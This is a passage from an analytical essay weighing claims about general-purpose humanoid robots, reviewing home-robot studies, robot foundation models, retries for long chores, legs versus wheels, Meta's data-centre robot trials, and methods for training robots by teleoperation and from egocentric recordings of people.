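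According to Wang's post, as quoted by Waters, serving "the massive opportunity ahead" requires training a general-purpose agent. This is true almost by definition if the opportunity is all physical work, but false if it is any large business, since dishwashers and robot vacuums sell very well and each does one job. A more interesting claim, between these two, is that one robot that does many jobs in the same place would be worth so much more than several single-purpose machines that it justifies the extra difficulty.

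### Pinto's robots in other people's homes

Pinto's group at NYU tested several of these abilities in real homes in 2023 and 2024. Meta researchers co-authored all three resulting papers, so Meta knew Pinto's work before the purchase, as it did Wang's. The group used Hello Robot's Stretch, which has a small wheeled base, a mast and one arm ending in a two-fingered gripper. It weighs 23 kg and cost $24,000 in November 2023.

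For the earliest system, Dobb·E, volunteers recorded 5,620 short demonstrations in 22 New York homes using the "Stick", a $25 reacher-grabber with an iPhone mounted on it. Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *On Bringing Robots Home*, used these 13 hours of recordings to train the part of the network that interprets images. They then tested the robot in ten other homes. For each new task, a person spent about five minutes recording 24 demonstrations, the policy trained for about 20 minutes, and the robot made ten attempts from different starting positions. Over 109 tasks, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

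Dobb·E needed demonstrations first, so the experiment shows fast learning in new rooms rather than zero-shot generality. The tasks were also very short, with an average demonstration of 3.8 seconds. In one home the robot failed all ten attempts to open an air fryer with a shiny handle. Its depth sensor worked poorly on shiny surfaces, and the handle had reflected a person during the demonstrations but now reflected the robot. The robot also failed every time to move an object between two shelves that looked the same. The policy used only the current camera image, which looked the same whether the robot had just picked the object up or was about to put it down. When the target was a red book on the other shelf, the robot succeeded 7 times out of 10.

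*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot could handle new objects in new rooms with no further training. A person scanned the room with an iPhone in less than a minute, and software turned the scan into a map of where things were. The user then named an object and a destination. The robot drove to the object, picked it up using a grip chosen by an existing grasping model, drove to the destination and let go. In ten homes it succeeded in 58.5 per cent of 171 attempts. The figure rose to 82.4 per cent after the researchers tidied up, clarified the object descriptions and left out objects that were too large, slippery or see-through. Small changes of wording could decide the result. For example, the robot failed to find the "grey eye glass box" but found the "grey eyeglass box". The robot also did nothing beyond picking things up and dropping them somewhere else.

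In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) trained a separate policy for each of five jobs: opening doors, opening drawers, picking up tissues, picking up paper bags and standing fallen bottles upright. Most of the policies were trained on about 1,000 demonstrations from some 40 places. The researchers tested them in 25 new settings with new objects, after placing the robot in front of the task. The policies succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 90 per cent when the robot could check its work and try again. The two policies tested on a different make of arm, without retries, did roughly 10 per cent worse.

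Variety in the demonstrations mattered a lot. For the bottles, Etukuru and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size, one with about 25 demonstrations from each of many places and the other with about 200 from each of five or six. The policy trained on the second set did 50 per cent worse in new places.

Each robot utility model works with different objects, in different rooms and, to some extent, on different robots, but does only one task. This suggests that a library of narrow policies could be an alternative to Wang's agent. At Dobb·E's pace of 24 demonstrations in five minutes, recording 1,000 for each of RoboCasa365's 65 single skills would take about 226 hours, less than six weeks of full-time work. Travel, bad recordings and harder skills would multiply that several times, but a company could still easily afford it.

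Something would have to choose the right policy at the right moment. Developers are now trying general AI models, not built for robots, for that kind of job. Auriga, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to direct a simulated robot's arm, gripper, torso and wheels, with at most 100 requests to the model per attempt. A customer might not be able to tell a good bundle of this sort from a general-purpose agent.

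### Robot foundation models in unfamiliar homes

The better argument for training one large model is that learning many tasks may make it better at each one. Physical Intelligence has produced much of the evidence. Its π0.5 model of April 2025 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company said it wanted the model to work in new places, not to acquire new skills or great dexterity, and admitted that the model did not always succeed on the first try. In December 2025 the company still fine-tuned its latest model, training it further on particular tasks, to solve a set of very difficult manipulation problems.

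Four months later, the company reported that it could often skip that step. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the new model matched fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of dexterous tasks, worked with unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and got a robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot. The accompanying paper, *π0.7* (2026), adds that the model follows varied instructions in unseen environments, including for multi-stage kitchen tasks. If these results hold up widely, a library of narrow policies has lost its main advantage. However, Physical Intelligence itself describes the recombining of skills as "first signs", and The Decoder's headline, *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, also mentions the flaws. The memory that the company added to its models in March 2026 also addresses the weakness that made Dobb·E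 fail at the identical shelves.

Comparisons by other developers show that such models still struggle in unfamiliar conditions. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) tested a newer model, LingBot-VLA-2.0, against π0.5 on long jobs that involved driving around and handling objects. The tests used two kinds of robot, with 15 attempts per job and setting. LingBot did better overall on both robots, but both models did worse when the robot started from a different position and had to handle unfamiliar objects, as it would in a new home.

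Nvidia found a limit on how long a task robot policies can complete. In its simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, no policy completed more than four complex subtasks, according to Yang (2026), in *NVIDIA shares how to evaluate general-purpose robot policies for real-world deployment*. Vague instructions consistently led to failure, and overly detailed ones sometimes did harm too. Simulated images still look different from real ones, so the test may be somewhat unfair to policies trained on real camera images. But people often give vague instructions at home, so failing on them is a serious weakness in a household robot.

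Yang also explains that many impressive success rates mean little because they come from too few attempts. If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. With 70 attempts and the same observed rate, the interval runs from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent, and it takes about 1,000 attempts to narrow it to roughly two points either way. Dobb·E's score on any single task is therefore very imprecise. Its overall success rate of 81 per cent is more reliable because it is based on 1,090 attempts, though these took place in only ten homes.

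### Why long chores are harder

A robot that rarely fails at a single step can still fail at many chores. If a chore has n steps and the robot succeeds at each independently with probability p, it completes the chore with probability pⁿ. At 95 per cent per step, it would complete a ten-step chore about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete 95 per cent of such chores, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 per cent of the time.

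Dobb·E had this problem in the laboratory. When Shafiullah and colleagues tested it on jobs with five to seven subtasks, it put a cup in a drawer and closed the drawer in 6 of 10 attempts, but put a muffin in a toaster oven and closed the oven in only 1 of 10. The formula is too simple for these cases, though, because the failures were not spread evenly across the subtasks. In both jobs, the main problem was releasing the object. When one step causes most of the failures, fixing that step can be enough to make the whole job work.

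Retries help even more. Let c be the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo, and allow one retry per step. The chance of getting through a step then rises from p to p + (1 − p)cp. For a chore with ten steps, the chance of finishing is:

| Success per attempt at a step | No retries | Half of failures caught | All failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
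| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

A robot that fails one step in ten but catches every failure does as well as one that fails one step in a hundred and never checks. Giving a policy a decent way to detect that the robot's hand is empty may be much easier than making the policy ten times more reliable, which is usually very hard.

OK-Robot had no such check. It ran through its stages in a fixed order, so an error at any stage ruined the attempt, and Liu and colleagues pointed out that stages that each succeed 80 per cent of the time or more can still give an overall success rate below 60 per cent. Etukuru and colleagues added a check by sending frames from the robot's camera to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, and asking whether the task had succeeded. If it hadn't, the robot returned to its starting position and tried again. Successful runs took 1.31 tries on average, so the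 retries added little time. If a chore consisted of five such jobs, the improvement from 74.4 to 90 per cent on each would raise the chance of finishing it from 23 to 59 per cent.

But GPT-4o mistook a failure for a success in 4.8 per cent of runs, which accounted for about half of the remaining errors. In a long chore, this is worse than an ordinary failure because the robot carries on, perhaps with an empty gripper, and spoils the later steps too. Retrying also works only if the failed attempt left things more or less as they were, as when a robot drops a paper bag rather than a wine glass.

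The value of retries depends on the workplace. A robot that scans parcels can check immediately whether the scan worked, while one that washes a wool jumper may not detect a mistake until an hour later, when nobody can undo it. This is a reason to expect general-purpose robots to succeed first at work that can be checked quickly and easily, even if people would rather have help with the laundry.

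### The case for a human shape

Wang gave no argument for the human shape, but other supporters of humanoids usually rely on three premises: buildings and tools fit people, recordings of people suit a robot with a similar body, and a single design for every job would sell enough units to make it cheap.

The premise about buildings is partly right. Stairs stop an ordinary wheeled robot, and Pinto's experiments revealed smaller obstacles. The Stretch's small wheels sometimes caught where carpet met bare floor. Its arm worked only up to about a metre high, which made light switches and high shelves difficult. When the robot pulled hard at a high point on a heavy door, it tipped instead of opening the door.

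A horizontal pull of about 38 newtons, roughly the weight of 4 kg, applied a metre above the floor is enough to tip a 23 kg robot if the edge of its base is 17 cm horizontally from its centre of mass (23 × 9.81 × 0.17 / 1). A person opening a stiff refrigerator door leans back and moves one foot, and a humanoid with good whole-body control can do the same. A wheeled robot needs a heavier or wider base, and a wide base may not fit between the refrigerator and the kitchen table.

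Still, most of this is a stronger argument for height, reach and two good arms than for legs. A wheeled robot can have a torso that rises and bends, and most warehouses, hospitals, shops and single-storey homes have the flat floors it needs. Ten of the Unitree H1's 19 motors are in its legs, while a wheeled base can move a robot across level ground with two.

Legs also use energy when the robot is standing still. Suppose the H1 waits with its knees bent and 40 kg of its mass centred 15 cm behind the knee joints. The two knee motors together must then hold about 59 newton-metres for as long as it waits, which turns battery power into heat. A wheeled base doesn't need motor torque to stand. Waters lists batteries and high costs among the commercial obstacles for humanoids. Legs make both problems worse, but wheels don't remove them. The wheeled Stretch runs for two hours at most on a charge,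 and its price was high for a machine with one arm.

Falls are probably the strongest objection to legs in a home, where a robot could land on a toddler or a glass table. If a 51.5 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, it releases about 400 joules, as much as a Stretch dropped from 1.8 metres.

Balance also complicates the most basic safety measure on industrial machines, the emergency stop, because cutting the power makes a standing humanoid collapse. Engineers can have the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this requires a working balance controller, and a fault in that controller may be why somebody pressed the button. A regulator can reasonably demand more evidence for such a robot than for one that stays upright when switched off. The usual remedies are to make the robot small and light or to keep people away from it, but both make it less useful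 in a family kitchen, where it has to reach the shelves and work near people.

Wang's premise about human experience gives a better reason for a human shape, but Pinto's group found a way to use human data without one. They gave people a tool, the Stick, whose gripper looked identical to the Stretch robot's on the iPhone's camera. As a result, 13 hours of recordings of people working in their own homes could train a robot that looks nothing like a person. But people won't carry a reacher-grabber all day, so this method can't use recordings of ordinary life, in which people use their bare hands. Robot hands with fingers have a real advantage in learning from those recordings. Legs have much less of one, because a recording of somebody chopping onions contains very little about walking.

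Progress on new robots weakens the premise further. If π0.7 can make a robot fold laundry with no laundry data from that robot, then a developer can combine data from robots of several shapes and choose the body that suits the job. Wang's two claims are in some tension, because the more general the agent becomes across bodies, the less it matters which body it has. The laundry result does not settle the matter, though. A defender of humanoids could reply that two robot arms resemble each other more than either resembles a human hand, so transferring skills between robots does not guarantee transferring them between people and robots.

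The remaining argument for a single humanoid design is production volume. Manufacturing costs often fall by a fairly steady fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, going from a thousand robots to a million cuts the unit cost by almost 90 per cent, so a design that suits every job could become very cheap. But the cost of a wheeled robot would fall at the same rate. If a humanoid costs twice as much at equal volume, its maker has to build almost nine times as many before the costs match. Robots of different shapes can also share motors, cameras, hands and software, so they would share much of the saving. The argument holds only if robots with legs can do far more jobs than robots with wheels, and the early customers are mostly businesses with level floors, which have the least need for legs.

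The word "humanoid" is also used for robots that don't walk. AI² Robotics raised $735 million at a $3 billion valuation for what The Robot Report, the trade site that republished Yang's article, calls wheeled humanoid robots. If Wang's claim covers these machines, which have a human-like upper body on wheels, the arguments from data and from tools support it fairly well. The claim is doubtful for most workplaces if the robot must walk. It is more plausible for homes with stairs, although falls are also most dangerous there.

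### The robots in Meta's data centres

Meta would like robots to do some of its own physical work. In August 2026 Wired reported, from interviews with current and former Meta workers, that the company was testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), two robots from the startup Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have worked on cabling at the Altoona campus in Iowa since June 2025. A single robotic arm from Kinova turns server power off and on. At the Prometheus site in Ohio, robots from ABB push components back into place. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled machines with a six-jointed arm.

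The simpler machines look even less like people. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a finger-like device that presses the power button on computers such as the Mac mini. tbreak adds a self-driving tug that moves heavy server racks and a wheeled robot that tracks inventory, both already in regular use at several sites. Meta has at least six kinds of machine for about as many jobs, and none of these accounts mentions one with legs.

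The results so far are modest. The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. The inventory robot has trouble with corners and loose cables, and its greyscale camera cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers lose time while batteries recharge and have to move some of the machines between buildings. One worker told Wired that a cabling robot that really worked could take over up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles, but this is a personal estimate, not a Meta forecast. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told Wired there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

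A data centre ought to be one of the easier places for a robot to work, because the floors are level, the racks are standardised and there are no children to avoid. The work is also easy to check, since the network shows within seconds whether a newly plugged cable carries data, and it is clear whether a restarted server has come back. Retrying failed tasks should therefore work unusually well, as long as the robot has not bent a connector. If robots are still slow and supervised in data centres after more than a year, a general-purpose robot for the home is probably further off than the best demonstrations suggest.

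The trials are mixed evidence for Wang's claims. Meta picked separate machines for separate jobs, which suggests that a buyer with specific work to do doesn't need to wait for a general-purpose agent. However, the tests at Altoona began almost a year before Meta bought ARI, when nobody was selling a general-purpose humanoid that Meta could have chosen instead. Several of the complaints are also about how few tasks each robot can do. A more general robot could read the indicator lights, replace the cable and go to the next building without help.

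The evidence on shape is clearer, though it comes from data centers, which suit wheeled robots. Meta has acknowledged internally that the robots are not equipped for the cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, where the connectors sit close together and a small slip can interrupt expensive computers. Walking would not help with that, because the robot needs finer hands and better control of them. This is closer to what ARI's investor said the company was working on.

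## Teaching by remote control and by recording people

A robot that plugs in closely spaced cables needs a policy with fine control of its fingers, learned from examples. Wang's post contrasted teleoperation with learning directly from human experience. One way to learn from human experience is egocentric recording, in which a person does the task with their own hands while glasses or a headset capture video and hand motion from their viewpoint.

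A teleoperated demonstration consists of the robot's own camera images and joint commands. An egocentric recording shows the scene and a human hand as viewed from a person's head, along with estimates of where the head, wrists and fingers were, but contains no robot commands. Yi Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that video alone cannot fully determine the forces either.

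Consistent with the words "not teleoperation alone", Xiaolong Wang's university group has used the same headsets to teleoperate robots and to record people. When it trained a humanoid on recordings of people, it added several hours of teleoperated data.

### Steering a robot with a headset

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) described the group's first headset system in *Open-TeleVision*. The operator wears an Apple Vision Pro, which tracks the head, wrists and fingers. Two cameras on the robot's head turn with the operator's head, and each supplies the picture for one eye. The control loop runs 60 times a second and works over the internet. A researcher in Boston used the system to steer a Unitree H1 in San Diego, about 3,000 miles away.

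The program first places the robot's wrists where the operator's wrists are, measured from the head. It then uses inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put a hand in a given place, to set the arms. The fingers need retargeting, because a robot hand has different proportions and fewer motors. At every instant t, the program looks for the finger joint angles qₜ that minimise:

Σᵢ ‖α vᵢ − fᵢ(qₜ)‖² + β‖qₜ − qₜ₋₁‖²

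Each vᵢ is an arrow measured on the operator's hand, and fᵢ(qₜ) is the corresponding arrow on the robot's hand. Five arrows run from the wrist to the fingertips, and two run from the tip of the thumb to the tips of the index and middle fingers. The factor α, which is 1.1 for the H1's hands, adjusts for the difference in size between the two hands, and the term with β discourages sudden jumps.

Cheng and colleagues recorded only 80 demonstrations, totalling about an hour and 40 minutes, and trained a separate policy for each job. In a test with 50 drinks cans, the H1 picked up 92 per cent and put 88 per cent in the correct bin. It also folded a towel in all five attempts, though a robot with a true success rate of 55 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

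Data from the robot's own cameras can still lack information the robot needs. The group also used the GR-1, a humanoid from Fourier, the company Meta later built its prototype with. The GR-1's gripper hid most of the can, and the policy had only about a second of memory, so it probably no longer had the colour in memory when it had to choose a bin. The robot put 60 per cent of the cans in the correct bin, and 100 per cent after the researchers stuck coloured labels on them.

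Steering two arms at once adds the risk that they hit each other or stretch into positions from which they cannot move smoothly. *Bunny-VisionPro* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2024), another paper from Wang's group, treats the arms as chains of spheres and penalises joint angles that bring the spheres too close together. A second penalty keeps the arms out of the awkward positions. The calculation takes about 16 milliseconds, fast enough to run 60 times a second. The headset's tracking still became inaccurate when some of the operator's fingers hid others, which made the robot's hand jerk.

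*OPEN TEACH*, a system from Pinto's group (Iyer, Peng and colleagues, 2024), uses Meta's $500 Quest 3 headset to control several makes of robot arm and hand, as well as the wheeled Stretch robot from Pinto's home experiments. One of the authors worked at Meta. The program copies the angles of the operator's finger joints. This worked badly for the thumb, so the program matches the position of its tip instead. Policies trained on the recordings succeeded 86 per cent of the time on average over ten tasks, some of them simulated. Part of that success came from reinforcement learning, which the researchers used to improve some of the policies after the demonstrations.

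### The cost of a demonstration

Ding and colleagues used teleoperation to collect 240 usable demonstrations of six tasks, from putting a toy in a box to pouring and stirring coffee. This took 229 minutes, or about 57 seconds per demonstration, and 301 attempts, of which about one in five failed. An older control method, with the same headset and robot, needed 460 minutes to produce the same number. Better software can therefore make teleoperation much faster, but policies trained on the better system's data still had modest results on long jobs. After 30 demonstrations of each job, the best policy finished sweeping the floor in 4 of 10 attempts and preparing coffee in 4 of 10.

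People demonstrate tasks much faster with their own hands than by teleoperating a robot. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) timed both methods in *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy*, a paper from Wang's group with co-authors at Apple. Including the time to reset the scene, a person wearing a headset needed 4.1 seconds to demonstrate a grasp and 4.9 seconds to demonstrate pouring. Teleoperating a humanoid took 19.7 and 37.3 seconds. Eight hours without a break would yield about 5,900 demonstrations of pouring by hand but only 770 by teleoperation. Most of the delay came from converting human movement to robot movement, because the robot lagged behind the operator and its arms had less room to move.

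The speed advantage is smaller for some jobs. In *HumanEgo*, Zhi Wang, He and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland found that a human demonstration took about 40 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for an experienced teleoperator. Recording people also saves on equipment. Qiu and colleagues' cheaper recording kit, a headset with an added camera, cost less than $700. With ten kits, ten people can record at once in different kitchens, while ten teleoperators would each need a robot, and somebody would have to look after the robots.

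### One mug, two recordings

Suppose a robot is learning to pick up a mug 8 cm wide. In teleoperation, the operator sees the mug through the robot's cameras and closes a hand in empty air. When the operator's thumb and index finger are 8 cm apart, as they would be around a real mug, *Open-TeleVision*'s scaling sets a target of 8.8 cm between the robot's fingertips, so they do not touch the mug. The operator notices and pinches further. If the robot's finger is too thick for the handle, the operator grips the body of the mug instead.

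The embodiment gap is the difference in shape, senses and strength between people and robots that keeps a robot from using human data directly. In teleoperation, the operator sees the effects of this gap as they happen and can correct for them. The recording then contains only commands that the robot received and what happened next.

With egocentric recording, the same mug goes through more steps:

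1. A person wearing glasses picks up the mug, which takes about a second. The glasses store video, and software estimates the positions of the head and hand.
2. Software removes the movement of the head. If a fingertip stays still 40 cm in front of the camera and the person leans 10 cm towards it, the measured distance drops to 30 cm, as if the hand had pulled back. To correct this, the software converts every point xₜ to T₀⁻¹Tₜxₜ, where Tₜ is the camera's position and orientation at time t and T₀ is its position and orientation at the start.
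3. Software finds the mug in the picture and works out how far away it is.
4. A retargeting rule translates the hand into terms that apply to the robot. For a two-fingered gripper, the thumb and index finger become the two jaws, and a small enough distance between them means "closed".
5. Training produces a policy that predicts where the hand should go next, given where the hand and the mug are now.
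6. On the robot, inverse kinematics turns each prediction into joint angles.

With recordings, the embodiment gap appears after the person has finished the demonstration. Zhi Wang and colleagues divide it into a gap in appearance, because the robot's camera will never show a human hand in front of the robot, and a gap in kinematics, because the robot's joints move differently. The person may have put two fingers through the mug's handle, which the robot cannot do. They also adjusted their grip to the mug's weight, but the recording doesn't show that.

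Small measurement errors add to the problem. If the opening in a mug's handle is 3 cm wide and the robot's finger is 2 cm thick, the finger has half a centimetre to spare on each side. An error of 1 cm in the estimated position of the hand makes the finger hit the mug. A teleoperator would see the miss and try again, but with egocentric recording nobody notices the error until the trained robot reaches for a mug.

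### Treating people as another kind of robot

Qiu and colleagues dealt with the kinematic gap by describing people and robots in the same 54 numbers. Six numbers give the orientation of the head. Each wrist has six for orientation and three for position, and each of the ten fingertips has three for position. A person has all of these body parts, and so does an H1 with five-fingered hands and a motorised neck. The policy learns to predict the next set of numbers from camera images and the current set, whether the example comes from a person or the robot.

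To deal with the appearance gap, Qiu and colleagues varied the training images by blurring them and altering their colours at random. They found no need to paint over the human hands. They trained the policy on 26,824 human demonstrations (about 28 hours), but also on a fair amount of robot data, with 1,552 teleoperated demonstrations (about 6 hours).

People worked about four times as fast as the robot, so the researchers slowed the human motion to match. In one test of picking up a box, the policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. Without the slowing it succeeded once, because the robot switched abruptly between human and robot speed. Without the shared description of the body it never succeeded. That version of the policy seems to have learned to tell human examples from robot ones and to keep a separate skill for each, so the robot learned little from the human examples.

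The main tests used an H1 with its legs switched off. In conditions like those in the robot's own demonstrations, adding human recordings made only a modest difference, raising successes from 42 to 49 of 60. In conditions missing from the robot's demonstrations, it helped much more:

| Task | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cup from hand to hand | 36 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
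| Grasping boxes and a can from the side | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Picking up a box from above | 15 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Pouring a drink | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All four | 59 of 170 | 101 of 170 |

Qiu and colleagues called this a relative improvement of nearly 100 per cent, but the totals show an improvement of 71 per cent. Some of the test conditions had also appeared in the human recordings, so part of the gain is unsurprising. But on a green tablecloth that appeared in neither dataset, adding the human recordings raised the robot's success at passing the cup from 10 times in 20 to 18. The recordings did not raise the success rate with one low box that was also in neither dataset. The policy trained on both sources also had far more data, so the experiment does not show whether the same number of extra hours of teleoperation would have helped as much.

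The human recordings also made it easier to move a skill to another robot. Qiu and colleagues gave a second humanoid, the H1-2, only five to ten demonstrations of its own. When they added data from people and from the first robot, it picked up unfamiliar objects more than twice as often as without that data.

*EgoVLA* (2025) builds a shared action space into a vision-language-action model, starting from a compact vision-language model. The model first learns from human video to predict where the wrists will move and how the fingers will bend, using the parameters of a standard digital hand called MANO. It then trains on robot demonstrations expressed in the same parameters. Inverse kinematics converts the predicted motion into that of a two-armed humanoid, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). Qiu and colleagues' simpler policy did not use language. *EgoVLA* still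 needs robot data, but only after it has learned the general shape of the movements from human video.

Meta's research glasses have played a large part in this work. *Project Aria* (Engel, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version as a tool for AI researchers. The glasses combine cameras with motion sensors, and Meta's software calculates the wearer's head and hand positions. EgoMimic, an early robot study with these glasses, trained on human and robot demonstrations together, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026). Estimates of its data sets by Qiu and colleagues work out at about 12 hours from robots, supplemented by about 4 hours from people.

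*EgoHumanoid* (2026) proposes the opposite balance for humanoids that walk while they work. It converts recordings of people into small hand movements and simple walking commands, which the robot's own controllers carry out. For future training, it recommends collecting a modest number of robot demonstrations of each task in a laboratory, then adding a large number of human demonstrations from many places, in line with the strong reading of Wang's sentence.

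### Points in place of pixels

Pinto's group tried to do without any robot data. A hand looks little like a metal gripper, but a thumb tip and a gripper's jaw can both be described as points in space. The handle of an oven door is the same set of points whether a person or a robot reaches for it. A policy that receives only these points is not affected by the difference in appearance.

Siddhant Haldar and Pinto used this idea in *Point Policy* (2025), which learns from points on a person's hand and on the objects. It needed several carefully calibrated cameras, so people could not record just anywhere. *EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cameras with a pair of Aria glasses. No Meta researcher co-wrote the paper.

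The first Aria glasses cannot measure depth directly, and their cameras' views barely overlap, so EgoZero calculates distance from the wearer's head movement. As the head moves, nearby points shift further across the picture than distant ones. This works only if the object stays still until the person grasps it. Liu and colleagues also tried a neural network that estimates depth from single images, but its errors exceeded 5 cm and every policy trained on its output failed.

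People recorded 100 demonstrations of each of seven tasks, which took about 20 minutes per task and about 2 hours and 20 minutes in total. The researchers then ran the policies 15 times per task on a Franka Panda, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. It succeeded in 74 of 105 attempts, or 70 per cent. It did best at opening an oven door (13 of 15) and worst at sweeping a board and putting a book on a shelf (9 of 15 each). None of the training data came from the robot or from the room where it was tested.

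A policy trained on images of the same demonstrations failed all 105 times. A simpler method, which extracted only the start and end of each grasp and moved the arm in a straight line between them, succeeded 34 times. It did nearly as well as EgoZero on the oven door, but it dragged the bread towards the plate instead of lifting it. EgoZero also failed every time when Liu and colleagues left out the training step that randomly shifts each demonstration by up to half a metre and turns it by up to 30 degrees. Without these altered copies, the policy was trained only on the positions in the recordings, which differed from those in the robot's workspace.

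The main weakness is precision. Liu and colleagues found errors of 1 to 2 cm in the hand positions, enough to rule out delicate work, and a policy that receives only points has no image to use to correct those errors. Someone also has to mark the important points on each kind of object.

Zhi Wang and colleagues later compared their method, *HumanEgo*, with five methods that learn from human video alone, including EgoZero and Point Policy. Each method had the same 30 minutes of Aria recordings per task and 40 attempts at each of four tasks. The five had average success rates between 1.9 and 45 per cent, and the point-based methods came last. They typically failed at the grasp, with the gripper slightly to one side of the object. *HumanEgo* averaged 92.5 per cent. It describes where the hand is relative to each object, erases the person's arm from the video and draws a gripper in its place.

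Researchers rarely get the best results from a competitor's method, so the low scores for EgoZero and Point Policy may somewhat understate how well they work. But the kind of failure is believable, given the errors Liu and colleagues themselves reported.

*HumanEgo* also compares equal hours of human recording and teleoperation, which Qiu and colleagues' experiment did not. An established imitation method called ACT, trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation per task, succeeded 51 per cent of the time. With 15 minutes of human recordings, *HumanEgo* reached 75 per cent. The two policies differ in design as well as in data, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the human recordings. Human recording also yields more demonstrations in the same time, about 45 in half an hour compared with 30 by teleoperation.

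### Pinto's work with Meta's glasses

Before Meta bought ARI, it had worked with Pinto on teaching robots from smart-glasses recordings. In November 2025, about six months before the sale, *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (Guzey, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presented AINA, a method for teaching a five-fingered robot hand from recordings made with Aria Gen 2 glasses. All 13 authors except Pinto listed a Meta affiliation.

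The newer glasses have two forward-facing cameras with overlapping views, which makes depth easier to measure. The distance to a point is Z = fB/d, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, a mug that shifts by 100 pixels is 50 cm away, and an error of one pixel changes that estimate by only half a centimetre. AINA can therefore follow an object while it moves, which EgoZero could not do. The policy receives the positions of 500 points on the objects and of five fingertips over the past second, and predicts the fingertips' positions for the next three seconds.

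For each task, a person made 50 recordings in about ten minutes, on any convenient table. They then made one more at the robot's table, again with their own hand, and software shifted and turned the other 50 to match it. In tests of at least ten attempts, the robot trained on all 51 recordings pressed a toaster lever and picked up a toy, each 86 per cent of the time. It never succeeded at either task when trained on only the first 50, and when trained on only the one made at its own table, it succeeded 30 per cent of the time with the toaster and 10 per cent with the toy.

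Guzey and colleagues used no robot demonstrations, corrections or simulation. Their robot was a Kinova arm with a prosthetic hand close to human size, which kept the embodiment gap small. It opened an oven in 12 of 15 attempts and a drawer in 11, while the better of two image-based policies succeeded in 6 and 1. Because the recordings did not capture grip strength, the researchers made the robot squeeze further whenever the policy brought the thumb within 5 cm of another finger.

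The results were less consistent when conditions changed. Guzey and colleagues raised the work surface to three different heights and made a new recording at the robot's table for each. The robot succeeded in 31 of 60 attempts across two tasks, picking up the toy and wiping. They described this as robust, which overstates a success rate of about half. AINA worked with a new toaster and a new eraser of similar shape but did poorly when a bag of popcorn replaced the toy.

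The people in these studies were also all giving demonstrations rather than going about their ordinary lives. Guzey and colleagues told them to avoid moving their heads quickly, because the glasses' cameras do not all take pictures at the same instant. Qiu and colleagues had them sit upright with everything within reach. When people moved naturally instead, the robot's successes fell from 21 to 18 out of 40, a difference small enough to be chance. If ordinary life is to supply their training data, robots would have to learn from people who turn, lean, glance at the clock and hold the fridge open with an elbow while making breakfast.

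## Whether more recordings of people make better robots

Robots can already learn a short task from half an hour of recordings made by somebody wearing smart glasses. Wang made the larger claim that "scaling" would come from human experience. That requires robots to keep improving as the recordings grow from hours to many thousands of hours. A method that works well with a small number of recordings may stop improving long before then.

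### What would count as scaling

A scaling relation is a formula that predicts how much a model improves as its developers add data, computing power or size. For data, one simple form is:

L = a − b ln D

D is the amount of training data, and L is the validation loss, the model's average prediction error on recordings held back from training. Researchers choose the constants a and b to fit their results. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, b ln 2, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many new hours.

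A lower error does not guarantee a more successful robot. With human recordings, the error measures how far a person's hand was from where the model predicted it would be. A 3 cm error halfway to a mug is harmless, but it adds more to the average than a 1 cm error at the handle, which means missing the mug.

A fair test of Wang's claim would keep the robot data fixed, multiply the human recordings by ten or more, and measure how often a robot succeeds at tasks chosen beforehand. If the success rate stayed flat, that would count against the claim, even if prediction error fell steadily. If spending the same money on teleoperation brought larger gains, that would also count against the stronger version of the claim, in which recordings of people supply most of the training data.

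### Twenty thousand hours at Nvidia

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) came close to running the first part of this test. They gathered 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, repair workshops and factories, and used software to estimate wrist and finger movements. The most precise recordings came from Apple's *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used Vision Pro headsets to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces.

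Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings. They then trained each model further on teleoperated demonstrations of the test tasks, usually 100 per task. The robot was a wheeled humanoid with its base and torso locked and 22 joints in each hand. It had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a deck, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap and transfer liquid with a syringe.

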